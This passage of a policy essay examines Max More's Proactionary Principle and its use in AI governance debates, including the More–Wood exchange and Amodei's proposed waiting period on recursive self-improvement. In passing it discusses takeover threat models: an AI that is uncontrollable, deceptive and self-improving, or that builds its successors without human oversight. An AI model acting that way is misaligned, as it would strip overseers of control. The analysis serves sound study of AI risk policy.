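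In the November 2005 draft, More put both instructions in one component, as items (d) and (e) of a list headed "prioritize decision criteria as follows". He never chose between two readings of that list. If the order is a ranking, triage comes first and expected value only breaks ties, so the agency would have to fund the malaria programme even if it saved only one person. If each item implicitly applies only when other things are equal, the list doesn't settle this case, because other things are not equal.

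Proportionality also makes it harder to justify restricting activities that have a small chance of causing a catastrophe, because it requires "both significant probability and severity" and More does not say how probable is significant. If he meant a fixed minimum, such as 1%, an experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people would be exempt from restriction, even though the expected death toll is a million. If the minimum falls as the harm grows, requiring "both" adds little, and the test becomes one of expected loss.

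Whether a risk meets a fixed minimum probability would also depend on the period over which officials measure it. An activity with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has about a 10% chance over a century. Those who want a restriction also bear the burden of proof, so they would have to show a significant probability for an event that may have no precedent, and therefore no record to estimate from.

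More's preference for measures against irreversible or lasting damage only partly solves the problem. It is part of prioritization, which helps people choose among measures, so it could favour a vaccine stockpile or a store of seeds over protection against a temporary harm. It cannot support a restriction that decision makers may not even consider. The same clause also gives priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, which lowers the priority of irreversible threats that are uncertain.

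A better repair would lower the required probability as the harm grows. If 1,000 expected deaths were enough to consider a restriction, a harm that killed a million people would qualify at a probability of one in 1,000, and one that killed a billion at one in a million. Weak precaution already lets such cases in, because Principle 15 sets no minimum probability, but this leaves open how plausible a threat must be before it warrants precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* raises this question, among others, about such official texts.

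### Two principles or one spectrum?

Holbrook and Briggle think More can present the two principles as opposites only by caricaturing precaution. Someone could just as easily caricature his principle as a licence to ignore every risk. In their view, nobody seriously proposes releasing wholly unknown chemicals or shutting down all industry. The practical difference, they think, is how much people should learn before they act and how much afterwards. They place the two principles on one spectrum and argue that both could lead to very similar policies. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, later objected to a similar two-way choice in More's writing on AI.

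In *Knowing and acting* (2013), Holbrook and Briggle also warn that people can use either principle to hide their values. An environmentalist who fears pollution and an investor who fears lost returns can both call themselves precautionary about fracking while wanting opposite policies. They note that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking and proactionary about solar and wind power. But they suggest that the principles could also help people bring such values into the open.

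They conclude that neither principle should serve as a decision procedure, and that people on both sides should settle the "burden of risk" case by case, including who pays for studies, how much evidence is enough and who answers for any harm. This describes well what a burden of proof alone leaves out. It is less helpful when the finished studies are inconclusive and someone must still decide whether drilling goes ahead.

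Steve Fuller, a sociologist and philosopher at the University of Warwick, pressed that point in an email debate published as *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013). He saw a big difference between presuming that fracking is bad until its backers show that it does minimal damage and presuming that it is good until its opponents show that damage is probable. Veronika Lipinska, Fuller's co-author, objected that Holbrook and Briggle had reduced precaution to a tool for inquiry. Holbrook agreed that their reading undermined precaution as a principle and said that this was their aim.

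### Fuller's proactionary politics

In Fuller's view, a burden of proof also includes "presumptions about where society is supposed to be going". In the exchange, he traces the two principles to rival views of what human beings are for. He says precautionaries see people as part of nature, while proactionaries see them as the beings who give nature its meaning and should keep transcending their biology. He suggests that each side organise politically. The first chapter of Fuller and Lipinska's *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) presents the two positions in its title as the century's "Defining Ideological Polarity".

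The resulting politics gives the state a much more active role than More's writings suggest. Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, pictures humanity as a "seasoned gambler" who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably". The state would encourage people to take risks, publicise the results and compensate those who are harmed. He says progress may be measured by "how freely and knowledgeably people accept greater levels of risk".

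That last idea departs furthest from More, who treats risk as a drawback to weigh against benefits. If two treatments work equally well, More's principle favours the safer one. By Fuller's measure, a society that knowingly chose the riskier treatment might have made more progress.

Fuller also relies less on forecasting than More does. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he argues that only the "real world" can adequately test technologies that combine many sciences. He adds that exaggerated benefits help large engineering projects get finished because they offset underestimated costs. More's devil's advocates and review panels are meant to catch such exaggerations. But Fuller keeps More's burden of proof, treating precaution as a "side constraint" that its supporters must justify in each case.

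Fuller's reliance on compensation makes the problem of irreversible harm worse. He says proactionaries think of "compensation for damages" where precautionaries see irreversible loss. But nobody can compensate the dead, and a gambler who keeps raising the stakes can afford to lose only if no single bet is ruinous. Fuller gives no rule for recognising a ruinous bet in advance.

In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith doubt that the political divide is new, since the left has long contained both technocrats and romantics. They also point out that people have very unequal information with which to steer science. But they credit the book with rejecting the view, common among transhumanists, that markets are enough, and with trying to secure fair access to enhancement.

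Fuller credits More with arguing that calculated risk-taking raises humans above other animals. Neither version 1.0 of the principle nor version 1.2, which Fuller cites, contains that argument. More seems not to have answered Fuller in print, but he describes the principle more modestly. His Munk Debates biography, *Max More*, calls it "a tool for making smarter decisions about advanced technologies". In a 2010 chapter, he denied arguing that "unfettered innovation is always best" and preferred many independent experiments to one direction set by a central institution, so he would probably reject a state that organises risk-taking. But Fuller did not invent the principle's ideological side, since More calls precaution "the enemy of extropy" in the same chapter.

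## How has the principle been used in arguments about AI?

Some writers on AI have invoked More's principle by name. Others have made much the same case under another label, usually "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting people try new technologies without prior approval and dealing with any harm afterwards. Still others have only attacked the precautionary principle. Attacking it doesn't commit them to More's principle, which also requires forecasts, comparisons and reviews.

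### Thierer's default for AI policy

The libertarian policy writer Adam Thierer recommended the proactionary principle for AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft essay from the Technology Liberation Front. He argues that lawmakers need a default position that applies until someone gives a reason to depart from it. They can set it closer to the "red light" of precaution or the "green light" of the proactionary principle, and he prefers the green light.

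Thierer's main argument is that engineers discover how a product fails when people use it, and then correct it. A rule that forbids use until someone proves safety stops this learning, and he, like More, considers the resulting losses mostly unseen. Thierer adds that precautionary rules can cover too little, because regulators write them against the harms they can imagine, while he expects most failures of algorithms to be mundane and hard to foresee. So he would rely mainly on voluntary standards before harm occurs and on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law afterwards.

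Thierer makes exceptions for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test, and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may too. Because he joins the conditions with "or", a catastrophic harm could qualify even if it were unlikely, whereas More's proportionality component requires both severity and significant probability. But Thierer also says that critics must prove a risk, not just suggest it, and he defends the weapons exception by calling the danger "abundantly clear". His test therefore gives little guidance about a catastrophe whose probability experts dispute.

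Thierer takes his definition from a sentence he quotes from More's 2008 text, in which More tells policymakers to protect the freedom to innovate while "thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects". He treats permissionless innovation and the "innovation principle" of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, as other names for the same idea. The innovation principle holds that governments should encourage innovations because the vast majority are beneficial and pose little risk.

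Equating the Proactionary Principle with the innovation principle or permissionless innovation keeps the first of More's ten components, freedom to innovate, but loses much of the rest. The innovation principle is a generalisation about how new technologies usually turn out, and permissionless innovation is a rule about who may go ahead. Neither includes a method for deciding whether a particular restriction is justified. In his essay, Thierer does call for proportionality and a full account of trade-offs. He also criticises rules that nobody revisits, citing a Deloitte survey that found that 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. But he offers no counterpart to More's devil's advocate, published forecasting methods or ranking of threats.

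Under permissionless innovation, a company may release an AI system that gives medical advice and answer for any injuries later. The company should also assess the risks first under version 1.2 of More's principle. Thierer's emphasis on trial and error is closer to Kevin Kelly's rules than to More's principle, and he quotes Kelly's view that technologies "must be evaluated in action, by action".

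### The same case under other names

Four years later, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, discussed Thierer's position under the name "permissionless innovation". They think it usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. They argue that nobody defends a free market in nuclear weapons, and that an AI system as transformative as the industrial revolution might have military uses of similar importance. Governments would then regulate it anyway, and would do so badly if they had not prepared.

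Winter and Bullock also reject strict precaution because it would prohibit such systems for the foreseeable future. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise, information and legal powers now, while imposing very little on companies. More's principle needs similar preparation, because its review component assumes that a competent body exists to reopen a decision, and Winter and Bullock point out that building one takes years.

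Gans (2024) examined the learning argument in an economic analysis of whether society should delay AI adoption. If regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The case is stronger if people can reverse adoption. The result therefore gives More and Thierer less support for releasing a system that nobody could withdraw, or one whose dangers a laboratory test would have revealed.

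The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went much further in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, he listed the precautionary principle among the "enemies" of progress, along with "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also wrote that slowing AI at all would cause deaths, and called such preventable deaths "a form of murder". The article doesn't mention More or his principle, and the passages it quotes would be hard to defend on More's terms. The comprehensiveness component of More's principle requires decision makers to estimate the deaths a technology might cause as well as those that delay might cause, and most of the other components are forms of risk management.

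In *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation*, the free-market Adam Smith Institute makes a milder version of the attack, describing regulation as something "we do after the deployment of a technology, not before". Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object to the rhetoric on this side of the debate. Their paper for the Emotional AI Lab, *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, accuses some policymakers in the United States and Britain of equating precaution with luddism to advance a libertarian agenda.

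### More's essays of 2023

In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than the newest version of ChatGPT at the time. More himself replied with an essay, "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress", which called the pause "a terrible idea".

According to *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023), More opposed the six-month pause because he thought that China and Russia were unlikely to comply and that it would hold back medical research and life extension. He also feared a "hardware overhang", in which computing power built up during the pause could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Under the comprehensiveness component of his principle, people should count such side effects and lost benefits. But More did support some restraints. He opposed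 connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI. If governments enforced the second preference, they would restrict AI companies more than a six-month pause would, since general-purpose models are the companies' main product.

His next essay, "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", drew a reply from the futurist David Wood on 23 June 2023. Wood made three objections, including that More had offered only two choices, stopping AI or rushing towards its benefits, and had left out careful development. More answered three days later in a comment under the post. He said his essay had listed measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, and that he wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm. He also said the Proactionary Principle "helps to determine the most reasonable level of cautionary measures". He wrote that it starts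 from a presumption of freedom, but that this doesn't mean nobody should be cautious.

Wood's second objection was about probability. More had borrowed from the writer Rohit Krishnan a list of eight conditions that supposedly all had to hold before AI could destroy humanity. The AI would have to be genuinely intelligent, agentic (able to pursue goals), able to act in the world, uncontrollable, unique, alien in its morality, self-improving and deceptive. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

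Wood replied that AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways. Someone might misconfigure or hack a system, for example, or several AI systems might interact in ways nobody foresaw. He said such risks add up and should not be multiplied together. If there are four independent routes to disaster and each has a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself four times, or about 81.5%. That leaves an 18.5% chance of disaster. (Simple addition gives 20%, because it double-counts cases where more than one route leads to disaster.)

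Both calculations depend heavily on their assumptions. Krishnan's conditions are unlikely to be independent, since an intelligent, self-improving system would probably also be harder to control. If the first condition has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the result rises from 0.4% to about 24%. Wood also says that a catastrophe would require adverse developments in two or more factors together. If at least two of four independent problems had to occur, each with a 5% chance, the probability would be only about 1.4%.

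More partly conceded the point. He said he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach" and had ended up treating the conditions as obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He still thought a list of obstacles suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but agreed that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of AI risks. He added that the proactionary approach applies to all of them. The concession matters for his principle because a risk of 18.5% is much more likely to count as "significant" under proportionality than one of 0.4%.

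### Liability or an agency?

Wood's last objection concerned regulation and distinguished harm from ruin. He saw merit in letting local failures happen and learning from them, but thought society needed to investigate first when a failure could be global. More had described precautionary regulation as blocking every innovation until someone proves it safe, and Wood replied that regulation "needn't be like that".

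More said this point needed a longer discussion, but replied that he wanted to avoid a central "Department of AI". He had already complained about regulators' incentives, and he added that agencies tend to fall under the control of the industries they regulate. He cited American nuclear regulation as a classic example of the harm agencies do. He proposed instead to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, contracts, product recalls and insurance.

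Liability works reasonably well for the local failures Wood would tolerate. If an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient can sue, which gives the developer a reason to test the system. A larger disaster could bankrupt the developer before it had paid most of the victims. Under one proposal, "shared residual liability", frontier AI firms would together cover damage above a threshold (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Insurance would raise the threshold, so the scheme could supplement the arrangements More prefers. But neither arrangement works for human extinction, since a company that expects no survivors to sue has no financial reason to fear extinction more than bankruptcy. More's reply defends his choice of institutions for handling harm but leaves Wood's question about ruin mostly unanswered.

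### The 2026 debate with Yudkowsky

In 2025, More published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", two essays about the singularity, the idea that superintelligent AI will bring a sudden break in history. He believes economic, social and organisational obstacles will slow the transition. The speed of change matters for his principle because people can learn by acting only if they have time to correct their mistakes.

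More returned to the subject in January 2026 in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other speakers were Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, who has long researched the future of technology. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence built with methods nobody can inspect will kill everyone. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AI could help prevent it.

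A fuller account, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), calls More the "architect of the proactionary principle" and heads his arguments "The Proactionary Pushback". Both labels are the summariser's, and neither account quotes More naming the principle, although he made arguments that fit it. He said that preventing AI development everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which would itself be an existential threat to freedom. He also doubted that many AI systems with different training would all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that a system with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to humans, would be as dangerous as one with a single objective.

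More also argued that language models were reaching the limits of scaling and had done nothing truly novel. That argument is now out of date. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

Yudkowsky thought he and the others disagreed about predictions, not values. If so, weighing harms and benefits won't settle the dispute, because each side will use its own predictions. More's burden of proof would then let building go ahead, whereas Yudkowsky would want proof of safety first.

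### A legal duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They concede that scientists don't agree on the probability, and say that most experts who warn of the danger do not call it likely. Their argument rests on the risk being above zero and the harm being irreversible.

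They then make the legal claims that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and that the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that together these create a duty to regulate AI. They think existing law falls short of it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a way to deactivate some AI systems safely but doesn't directly address extinction.

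More would reject the first claim, and the professors acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle means in law. Winter and Bullock object that even if extinction counts as an infinite loss, AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be infinite on both sides. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall risk if authoritarian states carried on developing AI.

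A government that accepted a duty to regulate would still have to choose between a ban, a licence, a delay and a safety test. More designed most of his principle's components for comparing options like these.

### Applying the components to Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI research. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Under the proposal, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer.

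The following application of More's version 1.2 to this proposal is the author's own, and does not come from More or Amodei.

| Component | Effect on the proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Opposes | Supporters must make the case, and AI cannot yet do what they fear |
| Objectivity | No answer | It governs how officials make forecasts, not what they conclude |
| Comprehensiveness | No answer yet | Officials would need estimates of both the lost benefits and the reduction in risk |
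| Openness | No answer | It requires officials to hear from patients, companies and the public, who may disagree |
| Simplicity | Supports | Counting days is easier than judging whether each model is safe |
| Triage | Opposes | Disease is a proven threat, while runaway self-improvement is hypothetical |
| Symmetrical treatment | Partly opposes | Officials must count the natural deaths that faster progress might prevent |
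| Proportionality | Unclear | More gives no figure for "significant probability", but the wait restricts only one use of a model |
| Prioritization | Divided | Irreversible harm to people ranks high, and uncertain harm ranks low |
| Renew and refresh | Partly supports | The length is only a starting point, but More would also want a set time for reviewing it |

Under the principle's comprehensiveness component, the missing estimates would have to compare the deaths a delay would cause with those it would prevent. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay on a model of AI progress. If ageing kills 100,000 people a day and superintelligence would end those deaths as soon as it arrived, a 126-day delay would lead to 12.6 million deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the wait would still save lives on balance if it cut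 the risk of extinction by more than about 0.16 percentage points. The assumption about ageing strongly favours opponents of the wait, and a slower or partial cure would lower the threshold. But the 126-day estimate does not measure how much the extra time would reduce the risk.

If nobody can supply that second number, More's burden of proof counts against the proposal. Amodei himself says AI is not yet capable of full recursive self-improvement, though it may be in the near future, so supporters have no past disaster to cite and would have to rely on forecasts and evidence from less capable systems.

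If the risk did qualify, More's 2008 text would require a restriction to be as narrow as possible "consistent with being effective", and Amodei's critics doubt that this one would be effective enough. Researchers could continue working with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock say would be only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. If the critics are right, More's clause could justify a much longer wait, even though it seems to favour a short one.

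More would probably object to the agency as well, because he distrusts regulators. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but says it cannot ensure safety alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

A voluntary wait is much easier to defend under the principle, since nobody has to justify a restriction that a company places on itself. It also resembles the self-regulation that More had suggested for nanotechnology. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already said it will try a 14-day wait. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than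 a few months apart. A company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't, so self-regulation is likely to produce shorter waits than a law that binds them all.
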